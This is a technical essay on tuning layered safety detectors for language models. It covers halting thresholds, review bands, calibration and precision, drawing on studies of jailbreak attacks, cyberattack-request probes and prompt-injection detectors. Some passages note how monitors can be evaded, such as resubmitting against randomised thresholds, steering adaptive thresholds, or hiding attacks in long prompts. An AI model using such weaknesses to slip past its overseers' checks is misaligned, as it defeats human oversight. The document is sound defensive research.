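Operators often justify layering checks by assuming that different kinds of detector make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards were two filters for unusual text, a guard model, two probes, an instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and a method that queries the model with several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority. An automated attacker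 tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Any safeguard could block a prompt on its own.

They distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse.

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Finds a separate prompt to beat each safeguard | Whether the same harmful requests succeed against both safeguards |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Sends the same prompt to both safeguards | Whether both safeguards fail on one prompt |
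| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks all the safeguards together | How often attacks get through the complete system |

*The three quantities that Alotaibi and Ahmed measure.*

Researchers who attack each safeguard separately obtain the first quantity. The joint-failure formula applies only to the second, because both detectors must examine the same prompt.

For that first quantity, the correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything. These correlations don't by themselves show that the safeguards share blind spots, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar correlation with no safeguards. They ran the attack three times on the unprotected model, and the average correlation between runs was 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement error.

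The likely reason is that the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others, whichever safeguard is present. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation between the safeguards. The automated grader that judged the model's answers was unreliable in borderline cases, but using a human reader's labels where they were available did not change the conclusion. A repeat on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, was inconclusive because too few attacks succeeded.

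The researchers sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786 of them. One of the text filters and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts.

On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the model itself would have refused nearly all of them. A lost detection therefore doesn't always mean a successful attack. To measure the damage from an early allow, an operator would have to check the main model's answer as well as the verdict the skipped check would have given.

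The third test ran attacks against the assembled system. With all seven safeguards, only about 2% of attempts succeeded, too few to compare with a prediction. Without the guard model, 57.3% succeeded. The predicted rate was 47.3%, the share of requests that had beaten each of the six remaining safeguards separately. The strongest of the six let through 64.7% by itself, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, less than half the predicted 17.4.

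Chance could explain much of the difference, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the safeguards. A single run against the undefended model succeeded on 74% of requests. By the joint-failure formula, two such runs with a correlation of 0.620 would both succeed on only 67%. A prediction based on separate tests of two safeguards that did nothing would therefore show a 7-point improvement. The pairs of safeguards they assembled fell short of their predictions by 7 to 9 points.

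The benign prompts involved no attacker search, so chance in that search cannot explain their results. Of 100 benign prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions around it, so the model responds to different text when the safeguards run together. Stopping after a block cannot reverse that block, but an early allow that skips either of these two safeguards also changes what the remaining stages examine.

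The value of a skipped check also depends on the attacker. The guard model cut the first attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguards and 19% against the guard model. It made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. The comparison is rough because searches against a safeguard could start from prompts found in the undefended runs. Still, an early allow that bypassed the guard model would have helped the first attacker far more than the second.

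## Choosing the threshold for halting

An early stage should halt on a request only if the later stages would probably handle it worse. The later stages can err by releasing an attack or by blocking a legitimate request, and the operator has to decide how bad each mistake is.

### The halting rule

Suppose a stage flags a request with score *s*, and a release rule allows later stages to clear it. Define:

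- p: the probability that a request with this score is an attack
- a: the chance that the later stages would release it if it is an attack
- b: the chance that they would clear it if it is benign
- M: the cost of a missed attack
- W: the cost of a wrongful block
- K: the cost of the computation that halting saves

Halting pays if

p·a·M + K > (1 − p)·b·W

The left side is the benefit of refusing at once, which comes from blocking attacks that the later stages would have let through and from saving the time those stages take to run. The right side is the loss from refusing legitimate users whom the later stages would have let in.

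In the invented example, A blocks 500 attacks and 99 benign requests. If the pipeline continued, C would release 90 of those attacks and 80 of those benign requests. Ignoring computation, halting at A is better if 90M > 80W, where M is the harm from a missed attack and W is the harm from a wrongful block. A missed attack therefore has to be more than about 0.89 times as harmful as a wrongful block.

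The computation saved by halting at A barely changes the break-even cost of a missed attack. Halting there cuts C's running time on these requests by about eight minutes a day, which is worth 27 cents at an assumed hardware price of $2 an hour. If a wrongful block costs $1, the break-even cost falls from 88.9 cents to 88.6.

The quality of the later stages matters far more. If C released only 9 of the 500 attacks, halting would be worthwhile only if a missed attack were at least 8.9 times as bad as a wrongful block. An earlier stage therefore needs a higher confidence threshold for halting when the judge after it is more accurate.

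Ignoring computation, the rule can also be written as a minimum probability of attack:

p > bW / (bW + aM)

With A's figures, a is 0.18 and b is 0.81. If both errors are equally bad, at least 82% of A's blocks must be attacks for halting to be worthwhile. The actual share is 83%, so halting is only just worthwhile.

That 83% is an average, but a threshold should depend on the requests near it. Suppose also that A has some strong patterns and some weak ones.

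| Patterns | Attacks blocked | C would release | Benign requests blocked | C would clear | Halting pays if M exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 420 | 60 | 19 | 10 | 0.17 W |
| Weak | 80 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 2.33 W |
| All | 500 | 90 | 99 | 80 | 0.89 W |

*Invented example: stage A's blocks divided by type of pattern.*

If the two errors are equally bad, the service should halt on requests that match strong patterns and send those that match weak ones to C. That leaves 40 avoidable errors a day: 10 benign requests that C would have cleared and 30 attacks that C releases. The total would be 80 if the service halted on both kinds of pattern and 90 if it halted on neither.

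Under the any-block rule, no later stage can release a blocked request, so a and b are both zero and the inequality becomes K > 0. Halting is therefore always worthwhile once a stage has blocked a request, and the halting threshold is the same as the blocking threshold. The operator still has to decide whether the stage should block at that score or leave the request to the others, and can use the same inequality to do so, with a and b now standing for the chance that every later stage would let the request through. If A were removed, B and C would let through 40 of the attacks and at most 80 of the benign requests that A now blocks, so A's blocks are sure to be worthwhile if a missed attack is more than twice as bad as a wrongful block.

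Few operators know all these quantities, so they use simpler methods that stand in for some of them.

### Capping the flag rate on benign traffic

The simplest method needs no examples of attacks. The operator runs the detector on a large sample of benign requests and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the scores exceeds it. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for the second stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ this way, so that it flags 0.1% of a benign chat corpus.

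Low caps require large samples. With 10,000 benign prompts and a cap of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The sample also has to resemble the service's own traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that thresholds set to block 1% of one benign corpus did not block 1% of another.

A cap limits the number of wrongful blocks but doesn't account for how many attacks the stage catches. In the invented example, A blocks 0.1% of benign requests, so it would meet a 0.1% cap even if it caught five attacks a day instead of 500.

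### Requiring a minimum precision

An operator may instead insist that, say, 90% of early blocks are attacks. If π is the base rate, R the stage's recall and P the required precision, the false-positive rate can be at most

F = πR(1 − P) / (P(1 − π))

For stage A, with a base rate of 1% and recall of 50%, this gives a limit of 0.056%, which A's actual rate of 0.1% exceeds. On a test set that is half attacks, the same formula would allow 5.6%, about a hundred times as much, so the operator has to use the base rate of live traffic.

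A check can also meet a minimum precision overall even when some groups of its blocks fall below it. All of A's blocks together would meet a minimum of 80%, even though half of those from the weak patterns are mistakes. Applying the minimum to each band of scores separately avoids this, provided each band contains enough labelled requests.

### Two thresholds and a review band

In the simplest review band, the two thresholds are equally far from a central score. GuardChain's band, for example, extends 0.15 on either side of 0.5.

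Kramár and colleagues call this symmetric band suboptimal and give a procedure for setting the two ends separately. It uses validation prompts for which the correct answer, the probe's score and the language model's verdict are all known:

1. Send every prompt to the language model and record the total weighted error.
2. Starting from the lowest score, let the probe clear prompts instead, and record how much error each step adds or removes.
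3. Starting from the highest score, do the same with the probe flagging prompts.
4. Combine the two lists, always taking next the step that adds the least error for each language-model call it saves.

The two ends don't interfere, so the procedure can work on them separately and then merge the results. It takes little longer than sorting the prompts by score. Step 3 is another form of the halting rule, because the error that a probe's flag adds is the penalty for blocking benign prompts that the language model would have cleared, minus the penalty for letting through attacks that it would have missed.

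Smoothing the lists before merging them can produce a policy that chooses at random between two pairs of thresholds. This helps meet an exact budget, but Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit it by resubmitting a prompt until it gets through. They also show that the setting with the lowest error never requires randomness.

The result depends on the error weights. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. These weights apply to error rates, so how one missed attack compares with one wrongful block depends on the base rate. At the invented service, one percentage point of false positives is 990 requests and one percentage point of missed attacks is 10, so one missed attack counts as much as 10 wrongful blocks. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would count as much as 100.

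They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but abandoned it because the probes missed too many. With that weight, the probe they later selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 9%. The probe's weighted error was lower than that of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weight of 1, but higher with a weight of 5.

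### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues built their cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. These requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The following table gives the errors of the probe and three language models before they are combined.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
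|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |

*Error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured for single detectors. The weighted error also covers long prompts, multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks.*

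The probe and Flash miss the same share of short attacks. Flash wrongly flags twice as many harmless security questions as the probe does, but the probe misses twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than either had alone. At the setting with the lowest error, the probe defers 8% of prompts according to Kramár and colleagues' main chart, but about 3% according to an appendix. The lower figure fits better with the cascade's cost, which is about a fiftieth of Flash's.

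Deferring more prompts beyond that point made the results worse. The halting rule predicts this, because when the probe is confident, Flash is more likely to overturn a correct verdict than to fix a wrong one. Pairing the probe with the larger Pro model gave no advantage at any budget, even though the cost estimate left out Pro's reasoning tokens.

The improvement is uncertain because the error bars of most settings overlap. This is mainly because probes trained from different random starting points vary in quality. Kramár and colleagues also identified the best setting by plotting the whole range on the test data, which tends to overstate that setting's performance, though they argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter. They add that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

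### When a detector's own confidence is enough

Escalation helps only if the next stage would do better than the first. A score near the middle shows that the first stage's classification is uncertain, but not that the next stage's would be more accurate. Whether to escalate at a given score therefore depends on how much more accurate the later stage is expected to be at that score, with errors weighted by their severity.

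The first stage's confidence is a good guide to when to halt if the later stage is about equally accurate on all the prompts it might receive, because the later stage then helps most where the first stage's confidence is lowest. Confidence is a poor guide if the later stage is accurate on only some kinds of prompt, or if both stages are less accurate on the same prompts.

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), for example, describes CT0, a small security model with about 4 billion parameters built at Alias Robotics. It has a fast mode, which reads a request once and returns a probability, and a slow mode, in which the same model writes out an answer. The two modes serve as successive stages.

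One test was to recognise whether a model's answer was a refusal. The fast mode was 94.8% accurate on 600 answers. It was 99.6% accurate on the 85% of answers that it scored below 0.3 or above 0.7. Its accuracy on the rest must therefore have been only about two-thirds, so the scores identified the difficult cases.

On another 600 answers, escalating the uncertain cases to the slow mode still lowered accuracy, from 96.5% with the fast mode alone to 82.3%, because the slow mode overlooked nearly half of all refusals. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that escalation helps only if the later judge is better than the stage that escalates.

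Developers can instead train a separate model to decide what to defer, using the content of the request as well as the score. They can also train the first stage together with the later one, so that the first stage becomes uncertain in the cases where the later stage can help. Kramár and colleagues note that such methods may beat any pair of thresholds but require more complicated training, whereas thresholds can be added to a finished probe. A learned rule can also fail on unfamiliar input, as GuardChain's did on disguised prompts.

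### Why escalation need not reduce false positives

Operators often add a review band hoping that a better judge will clear legitimate requests. But the judge can also block requests that the first stage would have allowed, and most benign requests in the band probably score near its lower end.

Suppose a score band contains 1,000 benign requests, 900 below the first stage's old blocking threshold and 100 above it. A judge that wrongly flags 15% of benign requests clears 85 of the 100 that the old threshold would have blocked, but blocks 135 of the 900 that it would have passed, so the band adds a net 50 false positives.

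CT0's results on jailbreak prompts seem to show the same effect. Mayoral-Vilches tested CT0 on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests from the public WildJailbreak collection.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of requests the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 0.889 | 0.067 | none |
| Fast mode, threshold 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.162 | none |
| Fast mode, with scores of 0.3–0.7 escalated | 0.944 | 0.148 | about 34% |
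| Slow mode as judge on everything | 0.966 | 0.143 | 100% |

*CT0 on jailbreak prompts.*

The cascade caught more attacks than the fast mode at 0.3 and had more than twice the false-positive rate. Mayoral-Vilches attributes both differences to escalation, but the cascade also used a lower threshold. Outside the review band, it flagged everything that scored at least 0.2, so it blocked requests scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 without consulting the judge.

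Comparing the cascade with the fast mode at 0.2 shows the judge's own effect. The fast mode flagged about 1,910 attacks and 34 benign requests, while the cascade flagged about 1,888 attacks and 31 benign requests. The judge read about 750 requests and cleared about 25 that the fast mode would have flagged, including 22 attacks and 3 benign requests.

All the extra false positives came from the lower threshold. If the cascade had used 0.3 throughout, its recall would have been about 0.878 and its false-positive rate about 0.052, both slightly lower than for the fast mode alone. The judge removed only three false positives, and it released 22 attacks.

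Whether that is a bad exchange depends on the base rate. The judge released 1.1% of all attacks and 1.4% of all benign requests. At the invented service, that would be 11 attacks and about 1,400 benign requests a day. Halting instead of escalating would then be better only if a missed attack did more harm than about 130 wrongful blocks. The estimate relies on three benign prompts, so the true figure could be very different.

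### Tuning all the stages together

Each stage in a pipeline changes the traffic that the next one receives, but operators often tune the stages separately on the same sample. At the invented service, attacks make up 1% of the requests that reach A, 0.5% of those that reach B and 0.25% of those that reach C. An operator who sets B's threshold using a base rate of 1% assumes that attacks are twice as common as they are in B's traffic.

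False positives also add up across stages. If an operator caps each of three stages at 0.2%, the pipeline may block up to 0.6% of benign requests. A better approach is to set one limit for the whole pipeline and divide it so that each stage catches the same number of additional attacks for the last benign request it blocks.

Joint tuning requires every stage's score for every prompt in a validation set. The operator can then test any combination of thresholds without running the detectors again. Two stages with two thresholds each and 20 candidate values per threshold give at most 160,000 combinations, which a computer can evaluate quickly. With so many candidates, the best one's score will be partly due to luck, so the operator needs a separate test set to estimate its real performance.

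Mayoral-Vilches tuned CT0's decision threshold and review band together for three classification tasks. In each task, a first stage combined several of the fast mode's scores. The chosen settings had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on harmful cases and accuracy on harmless ones) among those that escalated at most half the cases. Ties went to the settings with fewer escalations.

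| Task | Cases escalated | First stage alone | Slow mode alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.8% | 92.5% | 60.1% | 92.9% |
| Risky behaviour by AI agents | 9.3% | 73.7% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Vulnerable code | 36% | 84.1% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

*Balanced accuracy of CT0 on held-out cases.*

Tuning produced a very narrow band for phishing, where the slow mode performed poorly, and a wide one for code. The cascade clearly beat both of its stages only on code, where the first stage found more of the vulnerabilities (112 of 120, compared with 106) and the slow mode raised fewer false alarms (14, compared with 33). On the agent task, the slow mode alone scored higher than the cascade, but with only 236 cases the difference could be due to chance.

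### Statistical risk control

All the methods so far choose a threshold that did well on a sample. Statistical risk control adds a guarantee about future requests. Researchers have applied it to early exits inside a single neural network, and the same mathematics works for a pipeline of separate checks.

Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, state the guarantee for a threshold τ as

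P(R(τ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The risk R(τ) is the average loss on new requests. The operator chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of failure δ. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the method has at most a 5% chance of selecting a threshold whose true risk is above 0.1%.

To apply this to halting, the operator would:

1. Define a loss, for instance 1 if halting refuses a benign request that the later stages would have cleared, and 0 otherwise.
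2. Run every stage on a labelled calibration set drawn from live traffic.
3. Compute the average loss for each candidate threshold, plus a margin for sampling error.
4. Discard every threshold for which the total exceeds ε.
5. Of those that remain, use the lowest, because it halts most often.

Bounding the rate of a rare error requires a large calibration set. In the invented example, halting at A wrongly refuses 80 requests in every 100,000 that C would have cleared, a risk of 0.08%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 requests with no such errors, but a sample of that size would typically contain two or three errors. For an even chance of passing the test, the operator would need about 68,000 requests.

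Simpler versions of the method assume that the risk moves in one direction as the threshold rises. That is true of wrongful blocks, which become rarer, but not of a loss that combines wrongful blocks with missed attacks, which can be high at both extremes. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem with Learn-then-Test, which tests each candidate threshold separately and doesn't require the risk to follow any particular pattern.

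Wynn and colleagues' system stops a language model's computation at an early layer when material in the prompt might corrupt the answer. It measures loss against the answer the model would give without that material, so the loss is negative when the material helps. Learn-then-Test requires losses between 0 and 1, and earlier work met this requirement by counting negative losses as zero. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the losses and the tolerance together, which keeps the information about how much the material helped. They report the same guarantee with a speed-up of more than 50% over earlier approaches on nine tasks.

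The difference matters for halting too, because halting also prevents some errors. Halting on A's 599 blocks causes 80 errors and prevents 90. If both kinds of error count equally, the average loss is −1.7%, which would meet a tolerance of 5%. If the prevented errors are counted as zero, the average loss is 13.4%, and the method would reject the threshold even though it prevents more errors than it causes.

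The guarantee assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Attackers who change their methods violate this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a threshold can satisfy it and still fail on every request in a rare language or every attack of a new kind.

### Calibration

The halting rule requires the probability that a request is an attack, but a detector's score may not equal that probability. In a well-calibrated detector, for example, about 80% of the requests scored at 0.8 turn out to be attacks. Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the observed frequency of attacks.

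A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the detector's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For CT0, a constant of 2 lowered the calibration error from 0.126 to 0.052. Among decisions made with at least 90% confidence, the error rate fell from 9.6% to 2.9%. Accuracy stayed the same because the correction lowers the confidence scores without changing which answer scores highest.

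Calibration on one dataset may not hold on another. On the first 600 answers in the refusal test, the corrected model's error was 0.118. Its scores were accurate near 0 and 1 but too low in the middle, where the edges of a review band usually lie.

A difference in base rates between testing and deployment causes a larger and more predictable error. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on a test set in which half the prompts are attacks. A score of 0.9 then means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. If only 1% of requests in deployment are attacks, the operator has to multiply those odds by 1/99, which gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. A request would need a score of about 0.999 to have a 90% probability of being an attack. This correction assumes that attacks and benign requests are each the same kind as in the test set and that only their proportions have changed.

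A detector can also rank requests almost perfectly and still miss most attacks at its chosen threshold. Mayoral-Vilches tested the detector CT0 on 165 texts containing prompt injections and 70 harmless ones. When each injection was paired with each harmless text, the injection scored higher in 99.8% of pairs. But at a threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance, CT0 caught only 21 of the 165 injections. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught 88, still without flagging any harmless text, although 70 harmless texts are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 4%.

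The same threshold, 0.5, had a very different effect on a larger model from the same company. It blocked 145 of the 165 texts, but each text also contained facts the user had asked for, so the number of legitimate tasks the model completed on those texts fell from 154 to 17. When an attacker plants an injection in a document, even a correct block can prevent an innocent user's task from being completed, and the halting rule should account for that.

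### Drift

A threshold can stop working when traffic changes, even if nobody is attacking it. Kramár and colleagues found that longer prompts alone can cause this. One probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Another flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of long harmless ones.

The way a probe combines its scores for individual tokens helps explain both failures. Averaging over the whole prompt can miss a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, while relying on the highest scores makes false alarms more likely, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although its training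 data included no long prompts.

Bajpai and Hanawal argue that a threshold fixed on a small validation set is unreliable for early exits in general, partly because early layers can be confident but wrong. Their system keeps adjusting the threshold during use by trying several candidates and increasingly favouring those with the highest reward. The reward is the network's confidence multiplied by an estimate of how reliable that confidence is, minus a penalty for each extra layer. They report that the system ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the full network and lost less than 2% in performance.

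The method needs no labels during use, which would suit a safety pipeline, where labels are slow and expensive to get. But a second network, trained beforehand, estimates trust, and it may be just as wrong about a new kind of attack as the detector is. The threshold also adjusts to traffic that comes partly from attackers, who could try to move it in their favour. It is safer to let the system propose changes and have a person check them against recently labelled requests.

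### Separate thresholds by type of harm

A missed request for a spam template costs less than a missed request for a nerve agent, so a single threshold cannot suit both. The halting rule shows how much the threshold should move. With A's figures for what C would release and clear, the minimum probability of attack is:

| Cost of a missed attack, in wrongful blocks | Halt if the probability of attack exceeds |
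|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 4% |

*Invented example: the halting threshold for three levels of harm, assuming that C is equally reliable for each.*

Mayoral-Vilches found that one of CT0's decisions needed its own threshold. The model had to identify the 37 of 116 tool calls by an AI agent that should be allowed only on the basis of trusted input. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 9 and raised no false alarms. At 0.2, it found 28 and raised about 28 false alarms. The lower threshold is better if missing such a call does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is likely if the call could delete files or send money.

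Some wrongful blocks are also worse than others. Kramár and colleagues weighted false positives at 2 on harmless security questions and 50 on ordinary prompts. They considered an occasional refusal acceptable when a question closely resembled an attack, but wanted almost no refusals for other users.

Separate thresholds also have drawbacks. If each of ten categories is allowed to block 0.1% of benign traffic, together they could block 1%. The most serious harms also tend to have the fewest real examples, so their thresholds depend most heavily on synthetic attacks. The early stage has to recognise the type of harm before it can apply the right threshold, and a pattern filter can do this only if each pattern belongs to a single category.

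## True and false positives among early blocks

The halting rule depends on the precision of a stage's blocks, which can be low even when the stage refuses very few legitimate users.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the precision from the base rate π, the stage's recall R and its false-positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Before the check, the odds that a request is an attack are π to 1 − π, and a block multiplies those odds by R / F. In the invented example, stage A blocks 50% of attacks and 0.1% of benign requests, so its blocks multiply the odds by 500. With 1,000 attacks among 100,000 requests, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 500 to 99, which is a precision of 83.5%.

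If only 0.1% of requests were attacks, A's precision would be 33.4%, so about two in three refusals would be mistakes. On a test set that is half attacks, A's precision would be 99.8%. Its recall and false-positive rate are the same in all three cases.

When people judge whether an alarm is real, they tend to overlook how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this to software that detects network break-ins. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to two intrusions. Even if the software flagged all 20, only 66% of its alarms would be real if it also flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

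Recall affected precision much less than the false-positive rate did. At the lower false-positive rate, detecting 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduced the share of alarms that were real only from 66% to 58%. Doubling recall improves the odds that an alarm is real as much as halving the false-positive rate does, but recall cannot exceed 100%. Catching every attack would raise A's precision from 83.5% to 91%, while cutting its false positives to a tenth would raise it to 98%.

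Axelsson was mainly concerned that staff would learn to ignore the alarms. He cited research suggesting that operators of power stations and paper mills would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time, though nobody had tested this in computer security. Early blocking has no operator who could ignore an alarm, so the pipeline acts on every one, and each false alarm blocks a legitimate user.

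### Precision at each stage

| Stage | Attacks reaching it | Attacks blocked | Benign requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 99 | 83.5% |
| B | 500 | 250 | 198 | 55.8% |
| C | 250 | 100 | 297 | 25.2% |
| Whole pipeline | 1,000 | 850 | 594 | 58.9% |

*Invented example: precision by stage.*

C looks far worse than A, partly because it runs last. If C ran first, it would catch 710 attacks. It would also block between 316 and 514 benign requests: the 297 it blocks now, 19 that A blocks, and an unknown number of the 198 that B blocks. Its precision would then be between 58% and 69%.

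C's precision drops to 25% mostly because A and B have already removed 750 attacks, leaving 250. Even if C caught its usual 71% of those, its precision would be only 37%. It actually catches 40%, because attacks that get past A and B are also harder for C to detect. An operator who removed C because three-quarters of its blocks are mistakes would let through 100 attacks a day that no other stage detects.

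### Measured detectors at lower base rates

Many real detectors multiply the odds by far less than 500. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a fine-tuned language model that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out prompts. Their precision figures imply that a flag from this model multiplies the odds by about 75.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's finished session and alert an analyst if an attacker seems to have taken control. One detector scored an attacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions, so a flag raised the odds of an attack only about fourfold.

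| Detector | 0.1% attacks | 1% attacks | 10% attacks | 50% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A (invented) | 33.4% | 83.5% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Fine-tuned model of Shire and Kim | 7.0% | 43.1% | 89.3% | 98.7% |
| Session detector of Abbasi and colleagues | 0.4% | 3.9% | 30.9% | 80.1% |

*Precision at four base rates, partly calculated from the published error rates.*

Most published tests fall on the right-hand side of this table. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors like theirs. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

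The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests the service receives. The session detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those that resembled attacks. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A company whose customers work in computer security could therefore get much lower precision than a travel agency using the same detector.

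For agents, a detector's mistakes also accumulate over a task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore measures both the share of tool outputs a detector flags and the share of tasks in which it flags at least one. If its mistakes were independent, a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of tool outputs would interrupt about 3% of harmless tasks with 30 outputs each.

### Confident mistakes

Early blocking relies on high scores rarely being wrong. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, about 60% of them security-related prompts from public collections. In one training run, the fine-tuned model gave 32.1% of the prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less. Even a review band covering every score in between would have forwarded only 5% of the prompts, so nearly all the mistakes would have been early blocks.

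Among prompts from public collections, the model wrongly flagged 59% of those that contained an explicit instruction, such as telling the AI to act as a character, and 25% of the others. Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data. This cut the false positive rate from 48% to 0.1% on specially written prompts of the same kind, but the rate stayed at 31% on prompts from the public collections.

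Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't estimate how often the model would block ordinary users. But the rates do show that raising the halting threshold would not prevent most of these errors.

### The CASCADE audit

A detector's false-positive rate says little about what later stages would do with its mistakes. The audit of CASCADE provides some evidence, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş published the outcome of every request. They tested their own system on 5,000 records, of which 3,479 carried the label malicious and 1,521 the label benign, in three configurations:

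- **Rules only.** A set of 93 patterns flags or allows each request, and its verdict is final.
- **Pipeline without review.** A different rule module and a comparison with 565 reference texts feed a policy stage, which allows the request, blocks it or refers it to a person.
- **Pipeline with review.** The same pipeline also sends some of the referrals to a small language model, which can turn them into blocks.

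A referral is neither a block nor an allow, but calculating a false-positive rate requires counting every verdict as positive or negative. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore calculated the results both with referrals counted as positive and with referrals counted as negative.

| Configuration | False-positive rate, referrals counted | False-positive rate, blocks only | Recall, referrals counted | Recall, blocks only | Requests referred to a person |
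|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 6.05% | 6.05% | 61.05% | 61.05% | none |
| Pipeline without review | 11.70% | 1.51% | 94.77% | 0.80% | 68.5% |
| Pipeline with review | 11.70% | 4.73% | 94.77% | 42.28% | 38.6% |

*CASCADE's results under two decision conventions.*

Only outright blocks should count as early blocks, since a referred request still awaits a decision. By that count, the pipeline without review has a false-positive rate of 1.51%, but the rate is low mainly because the pipeline blocked only 51 requests, 28 of them attacks, and left 3,424 for a person to decide. Quoting its 94.77% recall alongside this rate would combine incompatible conventions, because the recall counts referrals as detections.

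The review model blocked another 1,492 requests, of which 1,443 were attacks. This raised the precision of blocks from 54.9% to 95.3%. Precision was this high partly because about 70% of the records were attacks. If only 1% had been attacks, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 8%.

### Halting at CASCADE's rule module

Inside the pipeline, the rule module flagged 2,906 malicious and 801 benign records. The later stages cleared 750 of those benign records and 77 of the malicious ones. They also flagged 468 malicious and 127 benign records that the rules had passed.

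The following table gives results calculated from the published counts for a CASCADE configuration that nobody ran. In this configuration, every flag from the rule module is an early block, and all other records go through the later stages as before.

| | Pipeline without review | With halting at the rule module |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious records stopped | 3,297 | 3,374 |
| Benign records stopped | 178 | 928 |
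| Recall | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| False-positive rate | 11.7% | 61.0% |

*Calculated effect of halting, counting both blocks and referrals as stopped.*

Halting would have stopped 77 more attacks but also blocked 750 more benign requests. It would be worthwhile only if a missed attack were more than 9.7 times as harmful as a wrongful block, or about 2,200 times as harmful in traffic with 1% attacks. Halting would also have turned 2,856 referrals into refusals before anyone had seen them.

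Nearly all of these false positives come from a single template, which places a text inside one of five fixed frames that imitate an agent's tool calls. About two-thirds of the records use this template. The rule module flagged all 747 benign records with such a frame, but only 54 of the 774 without one. The later stages cleared 723 of the framed records and 27 of the others.

If we count only the unframed texts, halting would have blocked 27 benign requests that the later stages cleared, and stopped 26 or 27 more attacks. The break-even harm ratio therefore falls from 9.7 to about 1, though it would be roughly 120 at a base rate of 1%. The later stages also wrongly flagged 127 unframed benign texts that the rules had passed, far more than the 27 they cleared. The audit is therefore weak evidence that later checks spare many legitimate users a wrongful block by a rule filter.

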